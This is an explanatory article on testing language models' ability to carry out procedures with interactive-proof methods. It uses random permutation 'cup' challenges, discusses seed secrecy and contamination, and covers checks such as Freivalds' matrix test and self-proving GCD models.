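# Testing whether a model can compute a procedure with interactive proofs and random challenges

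## Interactive proofs and what it means to compute a procedure

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true by answering questions that the verifier picks at random. The verifier checks the answers and decides whether to accept the claim. Theoretical computer scientists devised these protocols in the 1980s for claims about mathematical objects such as numbers and graphs, but a tester can use the same arrangement to check whether a language model can carry out some computation. The tester usually cannot see the computation inside the model, but can send it inputs and check its outputs. The model is the prover, the tester is the verifier, and each randomly drawn input is a challenge.

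### What random questions add to a written proof

In an ordinary proof, the prover writes a text and the verifier checks it, with no other communication between them. For example, a prover can show that 8,633 is not a prime number by writing down 89 × 97, which the verifier then multiplies. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasts proofs of this kind, which can be "written down in a book", with proofs that can be "explained in class". The lecturer's job is easier because students can interrupt where they are lost, whereas the author of a book has to answer every possible question in advance.

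But asking questions adds nothing if the questions follow a fixed rule, because the prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and write it down as a written proof. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) shows formally that a verifier that tosses no coins can check only claims that already have short written proofs. To check more, the verifier has to use coin tosses to choose questions the prover can't foresee. It can then check some claims for which nobody has a short written proof, though not with certainty, since a prover with a false claim may get lucky. The verifier has to trust its own coin tosses, but it doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works.

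Paradise's *Interactive Proofs for LLM answer verification* gives an everyday example of an interactive proof. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that a page is red at the top and green at the bottom. Bob takes the page out of her sight, tosses a coin, and turns the page upside down if the coin lands tails. He then shows her the page, and she says how the coin landed. If the page had only one colour, she could only guess how the coin landed.

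### The graph non-isomorphism protocol

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming. Proving that they are not isomorphic is less straightforward, because graphs with n nodes allow n! renamings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and every one of them has to fail. For 20 nodes, that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings. *Lecture 12* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, uses this second claim as the example of one that looks hard to check from a written proof but is easy to check by interaction.

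The protocol comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Both parties hold two graphs, G₀ and G₁, and the prover claims they are not isomorphic.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the nodes of that graph at random and sends the scrambled copy to the prover.
3. The prover replies 0 or 1, according to which graph it thinks the copy came from.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the coin. A single mismatch ends the test with a rejection; otherwise the verifier starts again with a new coin toss and a new scramble, until the prover has survived k rounds.

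The claim is true, for example, when G₀ is a path with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and G₁ is a star with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. If the verifier sends a graph with edges 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, the prover can tell that it is a copy of the star, because node 3 has three edges and no node in a path has more than two. The prover can identify the source of any copy this way.

Now suppose the claim is false because G₁ is also a path, with edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. There are 12 ways to label a path on four nodes, and a random renaming produces each with probability 1/12, whichever graph the verifier started from. The copy sent to the prover therefore carries no information about the coin, so even unlimited computing power would not help. The prover is right with probability 1/2 in each round, and since the tosses are independent, it passes all k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds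 and about 1 in a million for twenty.

All of this depends on the coin staying secret, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) require. A prover that could see the coin would pass every round even if its claim were false.

### False passes and false fails

The verifier can accept a false claim, which is a false pass, or reject a true one, which is a false fail. The soundness error is the probability of a false pass, and the completeness error is the probability of a false fail. A protocol has soundness error at most ε if the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most ε *whatever the prover does*. It has completeness error at most δ if some prover that follows the rules can get a true claim accepted with probability at least 1 − δ. In the graph protocol, ε is 1/2ᵏ and δ is zero.

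Soundness applies to every possible prover, but completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. A rejection in the graph game can therefore mean either that the graphs are isomorphic or that they are not and this prover is too weak to tell them apart. When testing a model, the claim is about the prover's own ability, so the verifier should reject a prover that is too weak to answer. A false pass then means judging a prover capable when it lacks the ability, and a false fail means judging a prover incapable when it has the ability.

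*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) evaluates language-model agents on six families of interactive tasks. In five of them, the verifier never rejects an honest proof, and in all six its chance of accepting a false claim is below 1 in 8 million. These figures account only for the verifier's random choices, so an agent that knows the right strategy can still fail if it makes a mistake while carrying it out.

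### From proving statements to proving abilities

The 1985 paper dealt with proving statements, for example about whether one number is a square modulo another. Yung (1990), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, presented at Eurocrypt 1989, applied the method to the prover's own abilities. Yung imagined that the US National Security Agency had announced a fast way to factor large numbers. Cryptologists would want proof, but the agency would refuse to show its algorithm. Yung proposed a statistical test on random numbers, with extra steps to keep the algorithm and the factors secret. The test assumed that factoring is hard for anyone without such an algorithm. Bellare and Goldreich (2011), in *Proving Computational Ability*, which they had finished in 1992, dropped the hardness assumption and defined a proof of ability, roughly a protocol in which passing implies that someone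 could use the prover to solve the problem. Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, connected interactive proofs to Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used interactive proofs more loosely, to argue that passing repeated Turing tests is evidence of a general capacity for sensible conversation rather than just a few lucky exchanges. More recently, the prover has often been a language model. Gozon and Tian cover "self-proving" models, which learn to convince a verifier that their answers are correct, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a human reviewer the verifier.

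In Bradford and Wollowski's odd version, the questioner is the prover, the person and the computer are verifiers, and a separate judge keeps the record. They assumed that human intelligence includes whatever machine intelligence can do, and that no bounded machine can simulate human intelligence. Under these assumptions, the test can distinguish people from machines with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. But the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, which is why Shieber called the upshot unclear.

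### The cup task

Graphs are awkward for testing a language model, so here is a simpler example. Five cups, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row. Someone rearranges them n times, each time in one of the 120 possible ways, chosen at random. The model receives the list of rearrangements and must give the final order of the cups.

Each rearrangement is a list of five positions. For example, the list 3 1 2 4 5 means that the cup in third place moves to first, the cup in first place moves to second, the cup in second place moves to third, and the last two cups stay where they are. Here is a challenge with three steps.

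| Step | Rearrangement | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 1 | 2 1 3 5 4 | 2 1 3 5 4 |
| 2 | 3 1 2 4 5 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 3 | 5 2 3 4 1 | 4 2 1 5 3 |

The right answer is 4 2 1 5 3. A random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. There are 120³, or 1,728,000, challenges with three steps, and each additional step multiplies that number by 120.

One way to get the answer, shown in the table, is to update the whole row after each step. Another is to follow a single cup through all the steps and then go back for the next. Cup 4, for example, moves from fourth place to fifth, stays there, and then moves to first. A third way is to merge the second and third rearrangements into one, 5 1 2 4 3, and apply that to the row 2 1 3 5 4, which again gives 4 2 1 5 3.

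All of these compute the same function. A function specifies only which output belongs to each input. Here, it pairs every list of rearrangements with a final order. A procedure is a step-by-step way of finding that output, and the same function can have many procedures. The phrase "the model can compute the procedure" doesn't distinguish between the two, so a tester who uses it should decide which one they mean.

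### Three claims a tester might make

Suppose a verifier draws 100 three-step challenges at random and the model gets all of them right. The weakest conclusion is that the model answered these 100 inputs correctly. It requires no statistics, but we learn very little from it, since a lookup table with 100 entries could have done the same.

A stronger claim is that the model can compute the function on most inputs, including the 1.7 million or so that the verifier never sent. The random draw supports this claim because a model that fails on a large share of all inputs is unlikely to be right on 100 inputs drawn at random from the whole set. The tester decides what share counts as "most". Under Shieber's definition, a prover has a general capacity if it is right on more than a threshold share of all possible inputs, with one half used for illustration. The threshold is below 100% because a prover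 may sometimes go wrong for incidental reasons. The claim still leaves any single answer in doubt. Gozon and Tian compare this to a patient who hears that an operation kills 1 in 100 people, but mainly wants to know whether they will be the one.

The most ambitious claim is that the model follows a particular procedure, such as updating the row from left to right. Correct answers alone cannot establish this, because following each cup separately gives the same final order on every input. Even a verifier that sent all 1,728,000 challenges would see no difference. Yung acknowledged this, describing the paper's definition of computational power as "oblivious" to how the machine computes. That was its appeal for a prover with a secret algorithm, but a tester who cares about the procedure needs further evidence.

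Bradford and Wollowski confused two of these claims when they presented the graph game as a test of whether an agent has an algorithm for graph isomorphism. They concluded from n right answers that the agent has one, with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. But n rounds with the same two graphs show only that the agent can tell those two apart. For the path and the star, it can do so by looking for a node with three edges, a rule that is useless on most other pairs. The probability is also wrong, because 1/2ⁿ is the chance that a guesser passes. The chance that an agent who has passed was guessing also depends on how common guessers were to begin with.

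### Whose failure the failure probability measures

The "failure probability" often given in texts on randomised tests is the chance that the test reaches the wrong verdict, not the chance that the model gets an answer wrong. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) expresses it using the two errors defined above, which bound the probability that the verifier errs. The model's error rate is the share of all possible challenges that it gets wrong, weighted by how often the verifier draws them.

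The chance of a false pass can fall while the model's error rate stays the same. Suppose the tester counts a model as capable of the three-step cup task if its error rate is 1% or less, and passes it only if every answer in the sample is right. A model with an error rate of 10% should fail. It passes a test of 50 independent challenges with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 1 in 190, and a test of 100 with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000.

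A pass mark of 100% can also fail capable models. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% counts as capable, but it has about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 challenges and about a 63% chance in 100. Under this rule, sending more challenges makes false passes rarer but false fails more common.

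## How the verifier draws random challenges

A verifier normally draws random challenges with a short program called a generator. *RLVE* (2025), a method for training language models on generated problems, defines a task as a text template, a generator that fills it with random values, and a program that checks the answer. A difficulty level controls the generator, so in the sorting task, for example, a higher level gives a longer list. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, with separate settings for difficulty, structure and style. These were built mainly to train models, but a tester can also use them to draw a test.

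### The inputs and how often each one comes up

The tester first decides which inputs the test covers. For the cup task, this means choosing the number of cups, the rearrangements allowed and the number of steps. A pass applies only to those inputs, so a model that passes with three steps may still fail with thirty.

The wording of a challenge is part of the input too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark in which a model tracks the values of several variables through a list of changes. Each problem comes in six text formats. On the easiest problems, small models were almost perfect in one format and close to chance when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet cells. A tester who wants to make a claim about more than one format should therefore draw the format at random as well.

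The tester also has to decide how often each input comes up, because the error rate weights each input by its probability. For the cups, the simplest choice is to give all 120 rearrangements the same probability at every step. Suppose the verifier instead swaps two randomly chosen cups at each step. There are 10 possible swaps, so in a two-step challenge the second swap has a 1 in 10 chance of undoing the first. A prover that always answers 1 2 3 4 5 would be right 1 time in 10, compared with 1 time in 120 under the uniform draw.

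In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) took their tasks from short programs that run on a tape of zeros. Only 28% of the outputs began with a 1, a bias that is easy to overlook. They corrected it by pairing every task with a copy in which all the zeros and ones were swapped.

A faulty shuffle can also skew the draw. A correct shuffle picks the first cup at random from all five, the second from the remaining four, and so on, so all 120 orders are equally likely. If the verifier instead goes through the five places in turn and swaps each cup with the cup in a random place, chosen from all five, the swaps can happen in 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways. Since 3,125 doesn't divide evenly by 120, some orders come up more often than others.

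### Input length

"Uniform" can mean two things when the length of a challenge varies. If the verifier draws uniformly from all cup challenges with up to 20 steps, more than 99% of them will have exactly 20 steps, because each extra step multiplies the number of challenges by 120. If it draws the length first, with each length from 1 to 20 equally likely, a prover that can't go beyond ten steps will still get half the challenges right. Running a separate test at each length and reporting each error rate is clearer.

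Most generators make it easy to set the difficulty of the problems. StateBench has problems with 8 to 64,000 changes. *Reasoning Core* (2026), a collection of generators for training, sets the difficulty with a single number that need not be whole. Where a whole number is needed, the generator rounds up or down at random, so a setting of 3.4 steps would give three steps 60% of the time and four steps 40%. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used 20 random problems for each choice of settings.

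### How many answers are possible

A prover that guesses among m equally likely answers passes k challenges with probability 1/mᵏ. With yes-or-no questions, as in the graph game, 20 challenges reduce this to about one in a million. With 120 possible answers, three challenges reduce it to 1 in 1,728,000.

The table shows how many challenges it takes to reduce a guesser's chance of passing to one in a million. It includes two tasks from *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for comparing model architectures. One is a running sum where only the last digit counts. The other is a version of the cup task that uses only the 60 *even* rearrangements, those that take an even number of swaps.

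| What the prover must answer | Best guess is right | Challenges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, equally likely | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| One of five options | 1 in 5 | 9 |
| Last digit of a running sum | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| Order of five cups, even rearrangements only | 1 in 60 | 4 |
| Order of five cups | 1 in 120 | 3 |
| Are the cups back in their original order? | 119 in 120 | 1,651 |

The last row also has a yes-or-no question, but the answer is almost always no. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) uses this form for the five-object task. If the verifier draws the rearrangements uniformly at random, a prover that always answers no passes 20 challenges about 85% of the time.

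Some testers rebalance the answers to avoid this. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) tests whether models can follow the state of a game character, such as whether Mario is small or super. The procedure generates 10,000 random sequences of events and then samples 100 that end in each state, so always guessing the most common state gives no advantage. The drawback is that rare end states count for more than they did in the original distribution, and the error rate describes the rebalanced distribution instead.

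A large number of possible answers protects only against a prover that knows nothing about the answer. Suppose a prover correctly follows three of the cups and guesses how to place the other two. It is right half the time, so it passes three cup challenges with probability 1/8. The cup task is no better than a yes-or-no question against this prover, so the verifier again needs 20 challenges rather than three.

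### The source of random bits

A uniform choice among 120 rearrangements takes about 6.9 random bits, so a 20-step challenge takes about 138. Programs usually produce these bits by stretching a short starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking stream. The same seed always gives the same stream. The benchmark in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning with conclusions that new evidence can overturn. Its seed and a few settings determine each problem completely.

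The same seed always produces the same challenges, which is useful for repeating an experiment but also lets anyone with the program and the seed work out the whole test in advance. If a tester leaves the seed of a public generator at 0, others could probably guess it and do this. A short seed is also risky because someone could try every value. A 16-bit seed allows only 65,536 possible tests, so someone could list them all, recognise the right one from its first challenge and look up the rest. A seed of at least 128 bits, taken from the source that the computer uses for cryptographic keys, avoids both problems.

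### Independent, fresh and secret challenges

The probabilities above hold only if the verifier draws each challenge independently of the others and after the model is fixed, and keeps it secret until asking it. An incapable prover can pass if any of these conditions fails.

A prover that is right exactly when the first rearrangement is even fails on half of all inputs, so it should pass 20 independent challenges about once in a million tries. If a bug makes the generator draw the first rearrangement once and reuse it in all 20 challenges, the prover passes the whole test with probability 1/2, even though each challenge on its own is still uniformly random.

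A human judge who follows up on weak answers isn't drawing questions independently. Shieber notes that choosing questions this way can expose an incapable prover much sooner, but the formulas for independent draws no longer apply.

The verifier needs new challenges for each test because, for any fixed list of questions, some prover can answer those and no others. If the verifier draws 20 three-step challenges in January and the developer trains the model on the answers in February, the model can pass in March with a table of 20 entries and no other ability. If the developer makes the table before the verifier draws the challenges, each challenge has a 1 in 86,400 chance of being in it. Deveci and colleagues released a frozen set of 1,440 problems, which lets researchers compare models on the same questions. If a model's developer had access to that set, a tester can draw new problems from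 the same generator.

Challenges can leak even when the draw is independent and the model is fixed. Suppose the tester sends the developer all 20 challenges the evening before, to check the formatting. Someone solves them with a script and puts the answers in the model's instructions, so the model can copy every answer even though it hasn't changed.

The cup test requires less secrecy than the graph game, where the verifier has to hide the result of its coin flip even after sending the scrambled graph. The challenge in the cup test contains everything that determines the answer, so the verifier has nothing to hide after sending it.

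### Why a random sequence tests more than a random step

A one-step cup challenge doesn't test whether the prover can apply a rearrangement. The cups start in the order 1 2 3 4 5, so the row after one step is identical to the rearrangement, and a prover can pass by copying it. From the second step on, the prover has to apply each rearrangement to the row that the earlier steps produced.

If the verifier tests this in isolation, with a random row and a single rearrangement, there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, and a prover that answers them all correctly may still lose track of the row over a long sequence. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about MD5, a standard function that turns a file into a short code through a long chain of operations. The paper argues that a model can't succeed by luck because every step depends on the one before.

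Suppose a prover in the cup task ignores one rearrangement and handles all the others perfectly. Each of the 120 possibilities for the ignored rearrangement leads to a different correct final order, so the prover is right exactly 1 time in 120, the same as a pure guesser, whichever step it ignored. A single mistake always leads to a wrong answer, because two different rows of cups stay different when later steps rearrange them in the same way.

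In some sequences, such as "x = 4, x = 9, x = 2", only the last step affects the answer. StateBench includes such problems alongside ones with counters and swaps, and measures each problem's *sensitivity*, the number of steps at which a changed value could affect the final answer. Average sensitivity is low when steps only overwrite old values and much higher with counters and swaps. A long challenge with low sensitivity may test little more than whether the model can find the last relevant line.

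### Odd-or-even counts compared with five cups

The simplest sensitive task is to track whether a count is odd or even. Suppose a coin starts heads up, each step either turns it over or leaves it alone, and the model has to output which side is up at the end. Changing any step changes the answer, just as with the cups. But there are only two possible answers, and the prover can count the turns in any order.

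*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the model a random dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, then asks it to keep a running total as new words arrive. This task has the same weakness, because although the total has many possible values, it doesn't depend on the order in which the prover adds the numbers.

The order of cup rearrangements matters. Applying 2 1 3 5 4 and then 3 1 2 4 5 gives the row 3 2 1 5 4, while the reverse order gives 1 3 2 5 4. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) uses rearrangements of five objects to check that results from counting tasks also hold when order matters.

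There is also a theoretical reason to use at least five cups. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) cites a 1986 theorem by David Barrington, which implies that many other tracking problems can be rewritten as rearrangements of five or more objects. These include simulating any machine with a fixed, finite number of states. The StateBench paper reports that idealised transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can track odd-or-even counts and the positions of four cups over sequences of any length without writing out intermediate steps. They can't do this for five cups if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

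The cup task also involves an odd-or-even count. Whether the final order is even or odd depends only on how many of the rearrangements are odd. A prover that counts these can rule out 60 of the 120 orders without following any cup, which improves its chance of guessing correctly to 1 in 60. Li and colleagues found that some models learn to use this count. In *Tasklets*, every rearrangement is even, so the count doesn't help.

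### Drawing the procedure at random

A verifier can choose a fixed procedure and draw only the inputs at random. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, using 30 textbook algorithms and 10 random inputs for each. But a model may have read about textbook algorithms many times in training, so a verifier who wants to know whether it can follow unfamiliar rules should draw the rules at random too.

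A common way to draw a random challenge is to generate a transition table, which lists the next state for every combination of current state and action. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) put the whole table in the model's instructions, with rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk." They named the states and actions with unrelated words so that ordinary word associations gave no help. With five states and three actions, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible tables.

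Samiei and colleagues also found that a low guess rate doesn't make a task harder for a model. They compared tables of 80 rules with either 2 states and 40 actions or 40 states and 2 actions. A guesser is right half the time with 2 states and 1 time in 40 with 40 states. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, was right only about half the time after 50 steps with 2 states, and always right with 40. The researchers suspect that the model struggled with 2 states because it had to find the right rule among 40 similar ones.

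In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested models with tag systems, which are simple rules for rewriting a string. At each step, the model reads the first letter, adds the letters assigned to it to the end of the string, and deletes the first two letters. If the rule for A is to add CB, then ABC becomes CCB. They drew 100 systems with five different letters, rules that add one to five letters, and starting strings of two to nine letters. These limits allow about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of rules.

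Random rules often let the prover ignore all but the last few actions. In a random table with two states, about half of the actions lead to the same state whichever state the prover starts in. If exactly half do, a prover that reads only the last ten actions will find at least one of these in all but 1 in 1,024 sequences, and can work out the final state from there. Even with a sequence thousands of steps long, the test would cover only the end.

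Larger tables retain information about the starting state better, but they can still lose it. Chapuy and Perarnau (2022) proved in *Short Synchronizing Words for Random Automata* that, when n is large, a random table with n states and two actions almost certainly has a sequence of at most a constant times √n log n actions that leads every starting state to the same final state. *On the probability of being synchronizable* (2013) shows that the chance of a table having no such sequence of any length shrinks in proportion to 1/n. These results concern sequences chosen for the purpose, and a random sequence may need to be much longer to have the same effect.

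The tester can rule this out by making every action rearrange the states, so that no action merges two of them. With five states and three actions, this leaves 120³ = 1,728,000 tables. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) calls machines with such tables permutation automata and reports that they were hard for small agents trained only by reward. On 86 of 103 new machines of this type, the agent's network did not encode the state adequately.

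Many random procedures are also too easy or stop at once, so generators usually filter them. Allchin excluded tasks that random play already solves. Deveci and colleagues generate a candidate problem, check that it involves the intended kind of reasoning, and reject it if not. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, wanted random machines that halt after exactly 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps, two for each combination of size and running time. They ended up with 116 instead of 120, because they found no machines with two states and an eight-symbol tape that ran for exactly 64 or 128 steps. (Accuracy fell as the machines ran longer.)

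Filtering is reasonable, but the error rate then applies to the filtered distribution, not the original. Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a small machine, which gave them an unusually exact starting point. They then selected test tasks by output length and complexity, and acknowledge that the selected tasks no longer follow the original distribution.

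### Why a transcript convinces only the tester

Suppose a company publishes a record of 100 cup challenges, all with correct answers. A few lines of code could have produced that record without a language model. Even if the answers came from the model, a reader can't tell whether the challenges were random, whether the model had seen them before, or whether the company left out bad runs.

A tester who keeps to topics that the program handles well will get an impressive conversation, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo". An outsider cannot tell it from an honest test. Interactive proofs are *non-transferable* in this sense, because only the verifier knows that the questions were random and secret. The surest remedy is to be the verifier oneself. A reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that published experiments have the same problem, and Shieber replied that readers of those experiments rely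 on trust.

A tester can reduce the need for trust by taking the seed from a public lottery held after the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model. Outsiders could then check that the challenges were random and newer than the model, but not that the model produced the answers. The challenges would become public as soon as the lottery took place, so the tester would have to ask them immediately.

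### A complete cup test

1. Fix the model version, its settings, the wording of the instructions and whether it may write out its steps or use tools. Record all of this.
2. Choose five cups, 20 steps and all 120 rearrangements with equal probability. This gives about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ possible challenges.
3. Set the number of challenges, say 100, and the pass mark before drawing anything.
4. Take a new seed of at least 128 bits from the computer's cryptographic source and keep it secret.
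5. For each challenge, draw 20 rearrangements independently, using the correct shuffle described above. Don't discard any that look too easy.
6. Send each challenge in a new conversation. Explain the notation with one worked step, ask for the final order as five digits, and don't say whether earlier answers were right.
7. Keep every answer, including blank and badly formatted ones. Don't repeat a challenge because the result was disappointing.
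8. Compare the number of correct answers with the pass mark, and then publish the seed, the generator and all the answers. Use a new seed for the next test.

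## How the verifier checks the answers

The verifier can check the prover's answer to a challenge by running the procedure itself. It can also build the challenge backwards from an answer it already knows, use a test that takes less computation than the full procedure, or require the prover to send a proof with the answer.

### Running the procedure

For the cup task, the verifier can work out the final order itself. A 20-step challenge requires copying five numbers 20 times, which a short program does instantly. This shows for certain whether each answer is correct, so it is the best method whenever the verifier can do the computation.

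The program has to be correct, though. A programmer could easily read the rearrangements the wrong way round, so that 3 1 2 4 5 moves the cup in first place to third. On the earlier three-step challenge, that program would give 4 3 2 5 1 instead of 4 2 1 5 3 and mark a capable prover wrong. Sending more challenges doesn't help, because the same bug affects all of them. Having two people write the program separately, working only from the instructions the model receives, and compare their results on a few hundred challenges is safer.

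The verifier also has to read the reply correctly. If it accepts any reply that contains the five digits in the right order, a prover can pass by listing all 120 orders.

A verifier who checks answers by running the procedure can only test for abilities they already have. Someone who can't factor large numbers can't use this method to test whether a model can.

### Building the challenge from a known answer

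Sometimes the verifier can choose the answer first and then construct a question to fit it. For example, it can use a *one-way permutation*. A permutation maps a set to itself so that each member is the output of exactly one input. It is one-way if computing the output is easy but recovering the input is infeasible for almost all outputs. The verifier draws a random input x, computes the output y, sends y and asks for x.

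Powers of 2 give a small example. As x runs from 1 to 10, dividing 2ˣ by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so every number from 1 to 10 appears once. If the verifier draws x = 6, it computes 2⁶ = 64, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 9. The prover must then find x. Anyone can try all ten values here, but there are far too many to try if 11 is replaced with a well-chosen prime of several hundred digits. The verifier can still compute the remainder quickly by repeated squaring, but nobody has published a fast way to recover x on an ordinary computer.

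Because this function is a permutation, every y has exactly one right answer and all values of y are equally likely. Drawing y directly would give the same distribution, but the verifier then couldn't solve the challenge.

However, planting answers often skews the sample of problems. A verifier that multiplies two large random primes knows the factors of the result, but a pass shows only that the prover can factor products of two large primes, and most numbers don't have that form. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem for training data in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. One example is a large prime p with the factors of p − 1. Finding those factors is generally hard, but one can choose them first and then test whether their product plus one is prime. For instance, 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, and 43 is prime. They warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns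 of the construction instead of a general skill. A model can also pass a test built this way by exploiting those patterns.

In the cup task, the verifier can choose the answer before it builds the challenge. It draws the final order and every rearrangement except the last at random, then works out the last one. For example, if the row before the last step is 3 2 1 5 4 and the chosen final order is 4 2 1 5 3, the last rearrangement must be 5 2 3 4 1. Exactly one rearrangement fits each time, so all challenges remain equally likely.

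### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Some answers take much less computation to check than to find. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires the verifier's algorithm to use less computation than any known algorithm for finding the answer. Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test for matrix products is a simple example.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, you multiply the numbers in row i of A by those in column j of B, pair by pair, and add up the results. If both matrices have d rows and d columns, the usual method takes d³ multiplications for the whole product. Multiplying one of these matrices by a vector, a single column of d numbers, takes only d².

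Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (44, 49). The verifier draws a random vector t from the four vectors whose two entries are each 0 or 1. It computes Bt, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Ct. If C were correct, the two results would match for every t.

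| t | Bt | A(Bt) | Ct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | accept |
| 1 0 | 5 7 | 19 43 | 19 44 | reject |
| 0 1 | 6 8 | 22 50 | 22 49 | reject |
| 1 1 | 11 15 | 41 93 | 41 93 | accept |

The verifier catches the error half the time. The last row also shows why t should be random. Multiplying a matrix by the vector 1 1 adds up each of its rows, and the two errors in C cancel because one is 1 too high and the other 1 too low. A verifier that always compared row sums would always miss them.

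The verifier accepts a wrong product of any size with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry e, in some row j and column k. The verifier accepts only if every entry of Dt is zero. Entry j of Dt equals e × tₖ + s, where s is the contribution from the other entries of t. Once those other entries are fixed, entry j is s if tₖ is 0 and s + e if tₖ is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them can be zero. Since tₖ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, entry j is zero with probability at most 1/2. The probability of acceptance can also be lower. If the prover had also written 20 in place of 19, the verifier would have accepted only with the vector 0 0.

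Checking the answer with one vector takes about 3d² multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that is 3 million, compared with a billion for the full product. Using ten independent vectors requires 3% as many multiplications as the full product, and a wrong answer passes all ten checks with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

The verifier has to draw t after receiving C, because a prover that knew t would be (1, 1) could send the matrix above. The order also matters when checking a determinant, a single number computed from a square matrix. Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* describes a way to check an AI system's answer for the determinant of a huge matrix. One step compares remainders after division by a random prime, which the verifier picks only after receiving the answer. The matrix A above has determinant 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.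 A prover that knew the prime would be 7 could send 5 instead, because −2 and 5 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. If the verifier wants to check the work later, Kaltofen suggests that the AI system get its random numbers from an online server that timestamps every exchange. The verifier can then confirm that each part of the proof came before the random number that tested it.

### Making the model prove its answer

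Freivalds' test needs only the answer from the prover. For other problems, the verifier also needs a *witness*, which is extra information that shows the answer is right. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) covers algorithms that return a witness with every answer, and how to prove that the programs checking the witnesses are correct. One of its examples is the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two given numbers.

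The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. The verifier can easily check that 53 divides both, but some larger number might too. The witness that rules this out is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A prover that claimed the GCD was 1, which also divides both numbers, couldn't find a witness, because every sum of integer multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

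Amit and colleagues trained small transformers to output both the GCD and the witness. They call a model that can do this reliably a *self-proving model*. Each transformer had 6.3 million parameters and learned only this task, on numbers up to 10,000. The verifier is a fixed program that accepts if the answer divides both numbers and the witness produces it, so it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the prover sends.

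The baseline model learned from examples with answers only. In *Transcript Learning*, the examples also included a witness that the verifier accepts. In *Annotated Transcript Learning*, they also showed the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the GCD and the witness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model wrote its own answers and witnesses, and training reinforced the ones that the verifier accepted. This requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, so the researchers began with one trained by Transcript Learning.

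*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), the latest version of the paper, reports the results of testing the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
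| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

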